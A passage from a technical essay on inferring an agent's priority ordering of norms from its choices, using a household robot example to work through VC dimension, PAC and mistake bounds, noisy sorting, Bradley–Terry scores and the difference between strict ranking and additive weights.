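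For the robot, the comparisons of injury with damage, damage with interruption, and interruption with cleaning form a shattered set. They have eight possible patterns of answers, and each pattern fits some ordering because three links in a chain can't form a loop. Adding the comparison of injury with cleaning produces a set that is not shattered, because if injury outranks damage, damage outranks interruption, and interruption outranks cleaning, no ordering can put cleaning above injury.

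A chain of n − 1 comparisons is always shattered in this way, so the VC dimension is at least n − 1. Riggle proved that it is exactly n − 1 by removing one comparison and one norm at a time from a shattered set, which shows that each extra norm can raise the dimension by at most one. With two norms the dimension is one, because a second comparison could only repeat or reverse the first.

A slightly different argument shows why n comparisons are too many. Suppose we can assign each norm its own comparison in which it favours one of the options. If the agent chooses against the assigned norm every time, every norm has an L somewhere, so none can rank first and no ordering produces this pattern.

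If the assignment fails, a 1935 theorem of Philip Hall's implies that some group of norms takes part in fewer comparisons than it has members. Removing that group and its comparisons leaves comparisons that involve only the other norms and outnumber them, so the same argument applies to this smaller set. The assignment can't keep failing forever, because each round removes at least one norm.

For ten norms, the VC dimension is therefore 9. Counting the orderings gives only an upper bound of 21, because shattering 22 comparisons requires at least 2²² (about 4.2 million) orderings, and ten norms have only about 3.6 million.

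### Why the slower-growing bound is worse

Blumer and colleagues proved that a class of hypotheses is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and gave a sufficient number of observations in terms of that dimension. In the form that Riggle uses, with d for the VC dimension, it is

(4/ε) × (d × ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

For fixed ε and δ, Riggle's formula grows in proportion to n, while the counting bound grows as n × ln n. Riggle presents the slower growth as good news for learning, but for ten norms, 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, his formula gives 1,872 observations, about ten times the 182 from the counting bound.

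The VC bound is larger because its constants are larger. An eleventh norm multiplies the number of orderings by 11, which adds 10 × ln 11, or about 24 observations, to the counting bound. It adds 40 × ln 120, or about 191, to the VC bound. The counting bound's increments grow as norms are added, but so slowly that the VC bound becomes the smaller one only at more than 500 million norms.

The large constants come from a part of the proof that is unnecessary for rankings. With infinitely many hypotheses, one can't simply add up the chances that individual bad ones survive. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues deal with this by imagining a second sample alongside the first. The hypotheses can produce only a limited number of patterns on the two samples together, so the proof adds up over patterns instead. This method can handle infinite classes such as additive weights, but each step loosens the bound.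 There are finitely many rankings, so the observer can count them directly.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, later removed the ln(1/ε) factor multiplying d, leaving a bound proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Only the constant can still improve, because Ehrenfeucht, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, had already shown that the number of observations needed grows at least this fast.

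Hanneke's method takes a majority vote among many hypotheses, each fitted to a different, overlapping part of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that three hypotheses are enough if each is fitted to its own third of the data. The constants in these proofs are enormous, as the figures for ten norms show:

| Bound | Observations for 10% error and 95% confidence |
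|---|---|
| Counting the orderings | 182 |
| VC bound of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | 1,132 |
| VC bound in Riggle's form | 1,872 |
| VC bound as Blumer and colleagues print it | 5,057 |
| Hanneke | about 268,000 |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | about 1.2 billion |

All these figures are upper limits on the same requirement, so the smallest is the one to use. Hanneke describes his constants as quite large and suggests refining them as the next step.

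An observer who wants an ordering may also not get one from voting. Suppose the three fitted orderings are a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. The majority then puts a above b, b above c and c above a, and no ordering fits all three predictions.

In the worst case, any method needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) observations, a result that Hanneke credits to Blumer and colleagues. In the example, this is 27. The minimum exists because, as with rare conflicts, a conflict that makes up slightly more than 10 per cent of situations can easily be missing from a short record. For ten norms, the true requirement is therefore between 27 and 182 observations.

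### Rare conflicts with grave consequences

PAC learning weights mistakes by how often they happen, not by how much harm they do. Suppose again that injury and damage conflict in one situation in 1,000, and that the observer has never seen such a conflict. An observer who wrongly ranks damage above injury may still predict 99.9 per cent of the robot's choices, and be wrong only in the cases where somebody may get hurt.

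Kasenberg and Scheutz weighted an injury at 40,000 and an interruption at 5 for their robot, so one unnecessary injury is as bad as 8,000 unnecessary interruptions. With these weights, an observer who got the interruption norm wrong once a day for 20 years would do less harm than one who got the injury norm wrong once.

Grave conflicts also tend to be rare because people try to prevent them. They keep toddlers away from broken glass and give robots ways to call for help, so that nobody has to choose between an injury and a wrecked machine. The safer a home is, the less an observer can learn from its ordinary routine about how the robot would act in an emergency.

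Lowering ε enough to cover the rare conflict takes many more observations. With ten norms and an error of at most one in 1,000, the counting bound rises from 182 to 18,101 observations. It is usually better to observe the common conflicts in ordinary situations and stage the few serious ones, in a simulator if necessary.

The observer can decide which conflicts to stage first by using demotion to test which predictions the evidence already implies, then listing the remaining predictions that involve injury.

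The PAC guarantee also assumes that future situations come from the same distribution as past ones, so an error rate estimated in the home no longer applies once the robot moves to the office with heavy doors.

### Learning by correcting mistakes

An observer can also start predicting immediately and correct the ordering after each wrong prediction. The natural measure is then the total number of mistakes. Limits on this number hold without any assumption about probabilities, even if somebody chooses the situations to cause as many mistakes as possible.

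The error-driven version of recursive constraint demotion starts with all the norms on one level and makes predictions using any ordering that fits the levels. After a mistake, it finds the highest level that contains a norm marked W in that comparison, then moves every norm marked L that is not already below that level to the level just beneath it. In *Tesar & Smolensky (1998)*, a note on the algorithm's history, Boersma (2010) traces this version to a 1996 report by Tesar and Smolensky and mentions a later correction.

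For n norms this procedure makes at most n(n − 1)/2 mistakes, because no norm ever drops below its place in the true ordering. The norm that really decided the comparison has a W and has not dropped below its true place so far. The norms marked L all rank below it in the true ordering, so moving them to just beneath the highest W cannot take them too far down. The top norm therefore never moves, the second moves down at most one level, the third at most two, and so on. Each mistake moves at least one norm down at least one level, so there can be at most 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) mistakes.

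The halving method makes fewer mistakes, at most log₂(n!). It predicts with the majority of compatible orderings, as Kuszmaul and Narayanan's method does.

| Norms | Constraint demotion, at most | Halving, at most | Any method, worst case at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 21 | 9 |
| 19 | 171 | 56 | 18 |

The last column is n − 1, the VC dimension. An adversary can force n − 1 wrong predictions by presenting a shattered set of n − 1 comparisons and declaring each of the observer's predictions wrong, because some ordering fits all those answers.

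Goldman and colleagues show that n − 1 mistakes can be unavoidable even when the learner chooses which two items to compare next. Such a learner can also keep its mistakes to n − 1. It adds the norms to a ranked list one at a time, guessing that each new norm ranks below the first norm on the list, then below the second, and so on. The first wrong guess shows where the new norm belongs, so each norm after the first leads to at most one mistake. With ten norms, the learner may make all 45 comparisons but guesses wrong at most nine times.

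The learner does worse if an opponent chooses the questions. As Goldman and colleagues point out, the opponent can keep asking about the pairs that Kahn and Saks's 3/11 result guarantees exist, and contradict the learner's prediction each time. With ten norms, the learner then makes at least 12 mistakes.

Halving must count the compatible orderings for each prediction, which can be slow. For two-norm conflicts, Goldman and colleagues replace the count with an estimate based on geometry. If each norm gets a random number between 0 and 1 and the norms are ranked by their numbers, every ordering is equally likely. The share of orderings that fit the evidence therefore equals the volume of a region inside an n-dimensional cube, which random sampling methods can estimate quickly. With high probability, the resulting method makes at most n log₂ n + 1.44 log₂ n mistakes, which is about 38 for ten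 norms.

The region has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region defined by "injury outranks damage" is convex, but the one defined by "injury or cleaning outranks damage" is not, so the method does not apply directly to situations with several norms.

A limit on the number of mistakes does not determine when they will happen. The observer may predict ten thousand choices correctly and then make the last mistake when the robot first has to choose between injuring somebody and damaging itself.

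### When only the chosen options are known

So far the observer has known what the robot could have done instead, just as Optimality Theory assumes that language learners know the competing forms. Many records lack this information. A shop's sales history, for example, lists what customers bought but not what they considered and rejected.

In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) study how to learn preferences from such a record. They describe each option by its attributes, such as a car's colour, and assume that customers compare options on the most important attribute first. Customers don't always get their favourite, because it may be out of stock or they may overlook it. The researchers therefore assume only that better options appear more often in the record, and look for the ordering that ranks the recorded options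 highest on average.

For yes-or-no norms, their method ranks a norm higher the less often the chosen options violate it. The assumption that better outcomes turn up at least as often as worse ones justifies this rule. If an outcome violates the higher of two norms and keeps the lower, then an otherwise identical outcome that keeps the higher and violates the lower is better, so it turns up at least as often. Adding up over all such pairs of outcomes shows that violations of the higher norm can't be more frequent than violations of the lower one.

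The sufficient number of choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of norms. With ten yes-or-no norms, 95 per cent confidence and an error of at most 0.1, Fargier and colleagues' formula gives about 11,000 choices. With 1,000 norms it gives about 19,000. These numbers aren't comparable with the earlier 182, because they measure error differently. They compare the average rank of the chosen options under the learned ordering with their average rank under the true one, and divide the difference by the number of possible options. Ten yes-or-no norms allow 1,024 combinations, so an error of 0.1 means the chosen options rank about 100 places too low on average. Halving the error takes four times as many choices, compared with about twice as many when the menus are known.

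The rule gives a sensible ordering for the robot's three choices about the puddle, the glass and the phone call. The chosen options never violate the injury norm, violate the damage and interruption norms once each, and violate the cleaning norm twice. The rule therefore ranks injury first and cleaning last, with damage and interruption tied between them.

The answer changes if the robot finds broken glass ten more times when it can't warn anyone. It vacuums the glass each time, so the record contains 11 violations of the damage norm, and the rule puts that norm last, even though the robot's ordering hasn't changed. The robot damaged itself so often because the only alternative was to let somebody get hurt, and the record of chosen options doesn't include that alternative.

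The assumption that better options appear more often fails here because the better ones are seldom available in the home. The assumption is more plausible for a shop where most products are usually in stock than for a robot whose options change from room to room. An observer of the robot should therefore try to record at least some of the options it rejected. Knowing that the robot could have left the glass on the floor is enough to prevent this mistake.

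## Allowing for mistakes in the observed choices

The counts so far assume that the robot always follows its ordering and that the observer never misreads its choices. In practice both make mistakes, and either kind of mistake puts a false comparison into the record. Here a wrong answer means any recorded choice that the true ordering would not produce.

### What one wrong answer can do

Suppose the observer has seen each of the robot's six pairs of norms conflict once, and one of the six answers is wrong. If the robot seems to rank cleaning above injury, the answers form a loop, because they also rank injury above damage and damage above cleaning. No ordering fits all six answers, and recursive constraint demotion stops before placing any norm, so the observer at least knows that something is wrong.

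If the wrong answer concerns two adjacent norms, there is no loop. Suppose a caller's chair is about to roll over the robot, and the robot notices too late to speak up. The observer records that interruption outranks damage. All six answers now fit the false ordering injury > interruption > damage > cleaning, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from them. Since three of the six pairs are adjacent, half of all single mistakes go unnoticed. With n norms the share is 2/n, or one in five for ten norms.

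An observer who asks as few questions as possible has no protection against mistakes, because an efficient method never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. The answers therefore always fit some ordering, and no loop can appear to reveal a mistake. A single mistake can also put several pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the observer is adding a tenth norm to a ranked list of nine by binary insertion, and the new norm belongs at the top. If it wrongly loses to the norm in the middle, the later answers will place it just below that norm, leaving five pairs in the wrong order.

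### Asking the same question again

The simplest protection is to stage each conflict several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each answer independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the majority of m answers is wrong to e^(−2mγ²), where γ is the amount by which that 80 per cent chance exceeds one half. Here γ is 0.3, so the limit is e^(−0.18m).

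To confirm a suspected ordering of ten norms, the observer has to test nine adjacent pairs. For 95 per cent confidence overall, the risks of error for the nine pairs may add up to at most 5 per cent, or about 0.56 per cent each. That requires 29 answers per pair, or 261 in total. To settle all 45 pairs, the risk for each pair has to fall to 0.11 per cent, which requires 38 answers per pair, or 1,710 in total.

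Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use but overestimates how many answers are needed. Calculating the probabilities exactly shows that 15 answers per pair are enough for the nine pairs and 21 per pair are enough for the 45 pairs.

The observer can ask even fewer questions by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead of the other, a rule that Gu and Xu (2023) analyse in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. If answers are 80 per cent accurate, each one multiplies or divides the odds by four. A lead of four answers therefore gives odds of 256 to 1, and a lead of five gives 1,024 to 1.

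| Rule for each pair | Nine adjacent pairs | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, from Hoeffding's inequality | 29 each, 261 in total | 38 each, 1,710 in total |
| Fixed number, from exact probabilities | 15 each, 135 in total | 21 each, 945 in total |
| Stop at a lead of four (nine pairs) or five (45 pairs) | about 60 in total, on average | about 375 in total, on average |

Accuracy matters much more than the number of norms. At 80 per cent accuracy, going from ten norms to twenty raises the Hoeffding bound for confirming an ordering from 29 answers per pair to 34. With ten norms, a drop in accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent raises the bound from 29 to 260.

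### Sorting with unreliable answers

An observer with no ordering in mind can use binary insertion to order ten norms with at most 25 comparisons, instead of settling all 45 pairs. If the observer repeats each comparison until one answer leads by five, the whole ordering is right with at least 95 per cent probability. The average number of answers needed is at most about 208.

For long lists there are better methods. Repeating every comparison in an ordinary sorting method takes a number of answers proportional to n(log n)², because longer lists need more repetitions per comparison. Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal showed in 1994 that a number proportional to n log n is enough. Gu and Xu found the exact constant. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the observer needs about

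(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p))) × n log₂ n

answers, and no method can do with fewer when n is large. I(p) is the information in one answer, which is 1 bit if answers are never wrong and 0.28 bits if a fifth of them are.

The first term in the brackets accounts for the answers needed to find the ordering, and the second for those needed to make sure that neighbours are the right way round. Gu and Xu proved that the total is the sum of the two, not just the larger. With 20 per cent errors the constant is 4.43, which gives about 147 answers for ten norms. That figure is only a guide, because the formula becomes exact only as lists grow long.

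Sometimes the observer can't repeat a question, or learns nothing by repeating it. An old record may contain just one conflict for each pair of norms, or the robot may give the same wrong answer every time. Braverman and Mossel (2007) study this case in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, using football leagues as one example. They point out that one shouldn't expect to recover the true order, because the order of each pair of neighbours depends on a single unreliable answer. With ten norms and 80 per cent accuracy, all nine of those answers are right only 13 per cent of the time. If any of them is wrong, swapping that pair gives an order that fits the record better than the true one.

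The ordering that fits best is still likely to be close to the truth. Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, no item in a list of n is out of place by more than a constant multiple of log n positions, and that the average error in position stays below a constant however long the list is. Their algorithm is too slow for practical use when errors are common. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) gives an algorithm that gets equally close in time proportional to n log n, as long as fewer than a quarter of answers are wrong.

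### Fitting one ordering to inconsistent answers

When no ordering fits every answer, the usual approach is to look for the one that contradicts the fewest. If all answers are equally reliable, that ordering also makes the observed answers most probable. If answers are 80 per cent accurate, each additional contradiction makes the observed answers a quarter as probable.

Suppose the observer has seen seven choices, each a conflict between two norms:

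- Three times the robot shielded somebody from a falling box and got dented, so injury seems to outrank damage.
- Twice it spoke up during a call to avoid being run over by a chair, so damage seems to outrank interruption.
- Once it kept quiet while a caller stood in spilled flour, so interruption seems to outrank cleaning.
- Once it vacuumed under a ladder with somebody on it, so cleaning seems to outrank injury.

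The ladder was a slip. The four priorities form a loop, so every ordering contradicts at least one choice, and two orderings contradict exactly one:

injury > damage > interruption > cleaning

cleaning > injury > damage > interruption

The ladder choice is the mistake under the true ordering, and the flour choice is the mistake under its rival. The two orderings fit the record equally well, but they differ on whether the robot would put a clean floor before somebody's safety. A program that prints only one best-fitting ordering would hide the other.

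Choosing the ordering that contradicts the fewest observed choices also works when the observations are unplanned, but it takes more of them. If the robot chooses between two options each time and a fraction p of its choices are wrong, the counting bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2√(p(1 − p))), which is five when p is a fifth. For ten norms, the observer then needs 906 observations instead of 182 to predict 90 per cent of the ordering's choices with 95 per cent confidence. The extra observations guard against a false ordering that fits well only because the mistakes happen to agree with it.

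Finding the ordering that fits the choices best is much harder than finding one that fits them perfectly. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, prove this for the strategy psychologists call take-the-best, which is strict priority with cues in place of norms. To guess which of two German cities is larger, a person might check whether each has a team in the national football league, then whether each is a state capital, and so on, and decide by the first cue on which the cities differ.

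Schmitt and Martignon show that finding the order with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete (strictly, deciding whether some order makes at most a given number of mistakes). Their proof starts from a known hard problem: given a network of points and lines, find the smallest set of points that touches every line. In terms of norms, it goes like this:

1. Take one norm for each point, plus a special norm s.
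2. For each point, add a choice showing that s outranks that point's norm.
3. For each line, add a choice showing that the norm at one end or the other outranks s.

Each norm placed above s contradicts one choice from step 2. To satisfy all the choices from step 3, the norms above s must include at least one end of every line. The minimum number of contradictions therefore equals the size of the smallest set of points that includes an end of every line. A fast method for finding the ordering with the fewest contradictions would also solve the network problem.

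They also prove that, unless P = NP, every fast method will in some cases return an ordering with more than 100 times the fewest possible contradictions, and the same holds for any other constant factor. The proof uses choices in which many norms favour the same option. When every conflict involves just two norms and the observer has one answer for every pair, the problem is still NP-hard, but Braverman and Mossel report that fast methods can get as close to the optimum as one likes.

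These results concern how the work grows as norms are added, but the problem can still be solved exactly for ten or twenty norms. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, inferred how shoppers rank the features of smartphones. Their method works through the 2ⁿ groups that could fill the top places instead of the n! orderings. The method for counting compatible orderings does the same, but theirs keeps the best-fitting order of each group instead of a count. With 16 features this took 1.85 seconds on a laptop of the time, while checking every order would have taken an estimated 14 years. Twenty norms need about 20 times as much work, which the same laptop could do in under a minute.

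For longer lists, Schmitt and Martignon analyse a greedy method. It places the norm that gets the fewest remaining choices wrong, deletes every choice that this norm decides, and repeats. If some ordering fits perfectly, the greedy method finds one, because in that case it does the same as recursive constraint demotion. Otherwise it contradicts at most n times as many choices as the best ordering. In one of their examples, it gets all six comparisons wrong when the best ordering gets only two wrong. When each conflict involves two norms and the conflicts cover every pair, *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) gives an exact method that is fast if the best ordering contradicts few choices.

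### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

Another way to handle inconsistent answers is to give each norm a numerical score and let the difference between two scores determine how often each norm wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929. If norms i and j have scores uᵢ and uⱼ, the agent keeps i in a conflict between them with probability

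1/(1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

The observer then looks for the scores that make the record most probable. So far every answer has had the same chance of being wrong, but in this model mistakes are more common between norms with similar scores. If injury beats damage 80 per cent of the time, and damage beats interruption 80 per cent of the time, injury must beat interruption about 94 per cent of the time, because the odds multiply (4 × 4 = 16 to 1).

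Elo scores, which come from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In the original system, the winner of each game gains K × (1 − its expected chance of winning), where K is a fixed number such as 32, and the loser loses the same amount. This makes the result depend on the order of the games, as *am-ELO* (2025) points out. Suppose K is 32 and two norms start at 1,500 and beat each other once. After the first game, the winner has 1,516 and the loser 1,484. After the second, the first winner has about 1,498.5 and the second winner about 1,501.5, so the norm that won last is ahead.

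Leaderboards of language models therefore usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once and convert the scores to the Elo scale. The scores then no longer depend on the order of the results, but a more serious problem remains when a robot rarely errs.

### Scores for a robot that never errs

L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other group. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes what happens when this condition fails.

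A robot that follows strict priority without error always breaks this condition. If one group contains only injury and the other contains the remaining three norms, injury never loses. If injury has beaten damage ten times out of ten, a gap of 400 points gives that record a probability of 39 per cent, a gap of 800 gives 91 per cent and a gap of 1,200 gives 99 per cent. Because a bigger gap always fits better, the best score for injury is infinite, so the model works only if the robot makes some mistakes.

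Butler and Whelan's solution is to sort the pairs by whether a chain of wins connects them. If a chain leads from i down to j but none leads back, the fitted probability that i beats j is 1. If chains lead both ways, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If no chain leads either way, they call the probability "arbitrary", because every value from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well. For an error-free record of two-norm conflicts, the pairs with arbitrary probabilities are exactly those whose order the observer cannot determine from the conflict graph.

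Most software avoids infinite scores by regularisation, which pulls all scores towards the middle. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), for example, subtracts a small multiple of the squared scores from the quantity it maximises. Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses a prior equivalent to giving each player one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. Sorting the resulting scores always produces a complete ranking, even when the record doesn't determine one.

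Suppose the robot is in its first home, where interruption and cleaning never conflict. It makes 21 choices without a mistake. Injury beats damage ten times, damage beats cleaning ten times, and damage beats interruption once. With Newman's prior, the scores on the Elo scale are approximately:

| Norm | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 10 | 0 | 1,970 |
| Damage | 11 | 10 | 1,565 |
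| Interruption | 0 | 1 | 1,400 |
| Cleaning | 0 | 10 | 1,135 |

Interruption scores 265 points above cleaning, which implies the robot would keep quiet in 82 per cent of conflicts between the two. But the record contains no such conflict and no chain connecting them. Cleaning has the lower score only because the robot met more puddles than rolling chairs. With ten chairs and one puddle, the two scores would swap, although the robot's ordering would be the same.

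The model also does not account for conflicts that involve several norms. When the robot vacuums broken glass because it cannot warn anyone, it may have done so because of the norm about injury or the norm about cleaning, and an observer can only guess which.

### Reporting what remains uncertain

The observer can report how probable each ordering is instead of giving a single ranking. In the example of the seven choices about the boxes, chairs, flour and ladder, an ordering that contradicts k choices gets a weight of 1/4ᵏ if all 24 orderings were equally probable at first and each answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Dividing each weight by the total of all 24 gives that ordering's probability.

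The true ordering and its rival with cleaning on top each get 30 per cent, and the other 22 orderings share the rest. Adding up the orderings that agree on a pair gives the probability for that pair:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Injury outranks damage | 95% |
| Damage outranks interruption | 80% |
| Injury outranks cleaning | 54% |
| Interruption outranks cleaning | 48% |

The observer can also give an interval for the rank of each norm. Injury has a 97 per cent probability of ranking in the top three. Cleaning has a 35 per cent probability of ranking first and the same probability of ranking last, so its interval has to cover all four places. The observer should therefore stage more conflicts that involve cleaning before dropping more boxes.

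For 20 norms, the method of Yee and colleagues needs only a small change. The computer adds up the weights of all the orderings of each group of norms instead of keeping only the best one. The resulting probabilities still depend on the prior and on the assumed accuracy. An observer who doesn't know the accuracy can put a prior on it too, which usually makes the results less certain.

Many leaderboards use the bootstrap instead. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing language models on scientific questions, draws 100 random samples from its results, refits the scores to each and reports how much they vary. This shows how much the scores depend on which results happened to be collected, but it cannot show that a kind of conflict is missing. If the observer resamples the robot's 21 error-free choices, cleaning will have more losses than interruption in almost every sample, so the bootstrap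 will give high confidence that interruption outranks cleaning. The observer should first check which pairs of norms are connected by a chain of wins, and give intervals only for those pairs.

### Mistakes that repetition doesn't cure

Repetition works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Systematic mistakes push the answer the same way each time, so repeating a situation only makes the observer more confident in a false result. Suppose a fifth of the staged situations have a flaw, such as a puddle the robot's sensor can't detect, that produces the wrong answer every time. If the observer stages one situation for each of nine pairs and repeats it 29 times, the chance that the 261 answers put all nine pairs in the right order is 13 per cent instead of 95. Testing each pair in 29 different situations is better, provided that they don't share the flaw.

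The order in which options appear is a common source of systematic error. Butler and Whelan describe taste tests in which people favour whatever they try first, and *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites several studies that found position and order effects in language models used as judges. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver proposed a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for this by multiplying the odds of choosing the first option by a constant.

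Suppose an agent would keep the higher of two norms 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) if order had no effect, but presenting an option first multiplies its odds of being chosen by nine. If the option that keeps the lower norm always comes first, the agent keeps the higher norm only 31 per cent of the time, and repeating the choice makes a majority for the lower norm more certain. If the observer presents the options equally often in each order, the agent keeps the higher norm 64 per cent of the time on average. In this model, balancing the order always keeps that average above 50 per cent, though the observer needs more answers than if there were no order effect.

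An agent may rank its norms differently in different contexts, so some disagreement between its answers isn't error. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies leaderboards that combine the votes of users with different preferences. It builds on Gölz and colleagues' finding that a single comparison from each user may not reveal which option has the highest average value, however many users take part. Asking the same user about the same task several times solves this, and the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect. An observer of the robot should likewise repeat some conflicts under the same conditions, as well as varying the conditions. If the answers agree within each setting but differ between settings, the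 robot probably isn't making random mistakes.

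## Checking whether one strict ordering fits the behaviour

Every count so far assumes that the agent follows strict priority and uses the same ordering in every situation, but either assumption can be false. The vacuum-cleaning robot adds up penalties, and people who judge driving seem to rank some rules differently in different scenes. An observer can test both assumptions by finding situations where the rival explanations predict different choices.

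### When weights act like a ranking

An agent with additive weights gives each violation a weight and chooses the option with the lowest total. Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights at 40,000 for injury, 200 for damage, 5 for interruption and 1 for cleaning. As long as no option violates any norm more than once, these weights lead to the same choices as the ordering injury > damage > interruption > cleaning, because each weight is larger than the sum of all the lower ones (5 > 1, 200 > 6 and 40,000 > 206). The highest-ranked norm on which two options differ therefore always determines the choice between them.

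Weights on yes-or-no norms act like a strict ordering exactly when each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones. If a norm weighed less than the norms below it combined, the agent would sacrifice it to keep all of them. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, meet the condition because each is one more than the sum of those before it. Chang and colleagues use such weights to score how badly a car breaks a rulebook, giving a rule with m rules below it a weight of 2ᵐ. For 19 rules ranked without ties, the weights run from 1 to 262,144.

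The condition is harder to meet when the number of violations matters. If one option can violate a lower norm up to k times more than another option does, that norm's weight must be counted k times in the sum. If k has no limit, no finite weights can reproduce strict priority. With the robot's weights, 41 interruptions add up to 205, so it would damage itself once rather than interrupt people 41 times. Under strict priority, it would avoid the damage no matter how many interruptions that required.

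That figure does not account for when the violations happen. Kasenberg and Scheutz discount the future, so each time step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. If the robot interrupted somebody at every step, it would take 51 interruptions to outweigh damage now. A floor that stays dirty forever adds up to 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), so it never outweighs damage on its own.

The robot's apparent ranking depends on this discount. In the phone call, warning the person carries a penalty of about 104, made up of 100 for the dirty floor and 4 for an interruption that may not happen, because the call may end first. Vacuuming the glass carries a penalty of 200. With a discount of half a per cent per step, the penalty for the dirty floor alone would be 200, so a robot with the same four weights would vacuum the glass.

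With additive weights, the robot also trades off small risks of a grave violation against lesser violations that are certain to happen. Injury has 200 times the weight of damage, so the robot accepts certain damage only to avoid a risk of injury above about 1 in 200. A robot that gave strict priority to reducing the risk of injury would accept damage to avoid any risk, however small.

### Situations that separate ranking from weighing

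A conflict between one violation of one norm and one violation of another cannot distinguish the two models, because an additive agent also keeps the norm with the greater weight. For example, a second robot with weights of 10 for injury, 4 for damage, 3 for interruption and 2 for cleaning chooses as the original does in all six one-against-one conflicts. But interruption and cleaning have a combined weight of 5, more than the 4 for damage, so during the phone call it vacuums the glass. Linguists call it a gang effect when lesser constraints together override a greater one.

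To test for gang effects, the observer can put each norm against all the norms below it at once:

| Norm at stake on one side | Norms at stake on the other |
|---|---|
| Injury | Damage, interruption and cleaning |
| Damage | Interruption and cleaning |
| Interruption | Cleaning |

The phone call already provides the comparison for damage, since the original robot could protect itself and the person only by interrupting the call and leaving the floor dirty. If an agent keeps the higher norm in all n − 1 comparisons, any weights that fit its choices must meet the condition for acting like a ranking, so the agent will follow the ordering in every comparison of yes-or-no norms. These comparisons also confirm the ordering, because each one sets a norm against the next one down. Checking for gang effects therefore takes no extra comparisons, although the situations are harder to stage.

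For norms that count violations, the observer has to try large numbers. The observer can have the robot choose between one instance of damage and 1 interruption, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. If we ignore discounting, the original robot's choice first changes at 64 interruptions, and with five more questions between 32 and 64 the observer can locate the switch at about 40. In total, it takes twelve questions to measure how many interruptions the robot will accept to avoid one instance of damage.

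One switch of this kind rules out strict priority, unless it was a mistake. But no finite number of choices can rule out weights, because a robot that accepts 1,000 interruptions to avoid one instance of damage may follow strict priority or may weigh damage more than 1,000 times as heavily as an interruption. An observer who only wants to predict the robot's choices can stop testing at the largest number of interruptions that could arise in practice.

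### When weights fit and no ordering does

The second robot's choices, read as ranking conditions, contradict one another. They require damage to outrank both interruption and cleaning, but also require interruption or cleaning to outrank damage. Each of the three norms has an L in at least one condition, so recursive constraint demotion cannot place any of them. An observer who attributed the contradiction to random error would discard a valid observation.

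Before doing that, the observer should check whether some set of weights fits. Each comparison gives an inequality: the chosen option's weighted violations must total less than the rejected option's. Linear programming, a method for solving such inequalities, either finds suitable weights or shows that none exist. None exist exactly when the observer can pick some of the comparisons, repeating them if necessary, so that the chosen options together violate every norm at least as often as the rejected ones.

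A loop of one-against-one choices fails this test. Suppose a robot follows the injury norm over the damage norm, the damage norm over the cleaning norm, and the cleaning norm over the injury norm. Its three chosen options together violate each norm once, and so do the three rejected ones, so weights cannot explain the loop, although they can explain gang effects.

Weights fit more patterns of behaviour than orderings do, but they should not need far more data to learn. Bane, Riggle and Sonderegger (2010) showed in *The VC dimension of constraint-based grammars* that n weighted constraints have the same VC dimension as n ranked ones, n − 1. They call this somewhat surprising, because n constraints have at most n! rankings but infinitely many weightings, and they conclude that the difficulty of learning gives no reason to prefer either model.

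The dimension is at least n − 1 because weights can imitate any ordering on a chain of two-norm conflicts. It is also at most n − 1 because, for any n comparisons, some pattern of answers is impossible with positive weights. Each comparison can be written as a row of n numbers, giving how much more the second option violates each norm than the first. The agent chooses the first option when the row's weighted sum is positive. Some combination of multiples of the rows, possibly negative but not all zero, always adds up to either a row of zeros or a row of ones. The weighted sum of this new row is zero or more, so the agent cannot give the answers that would make every nonzero multiple contribute a negative amount.

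Strict orderings and weights may still need different numbers of observations when their VC dimensions are equal. Ten yes-or-no norms have 3.6 million orderings, but a standard count of how planes divide space allows up to about 10³² sets of weights that lead to different choices. For 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the counting bound is 182 observations for orderings and about 770 for weights. Both figures are upper limits, so the true gap may be smaller.

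### Inferring weights from behaviour

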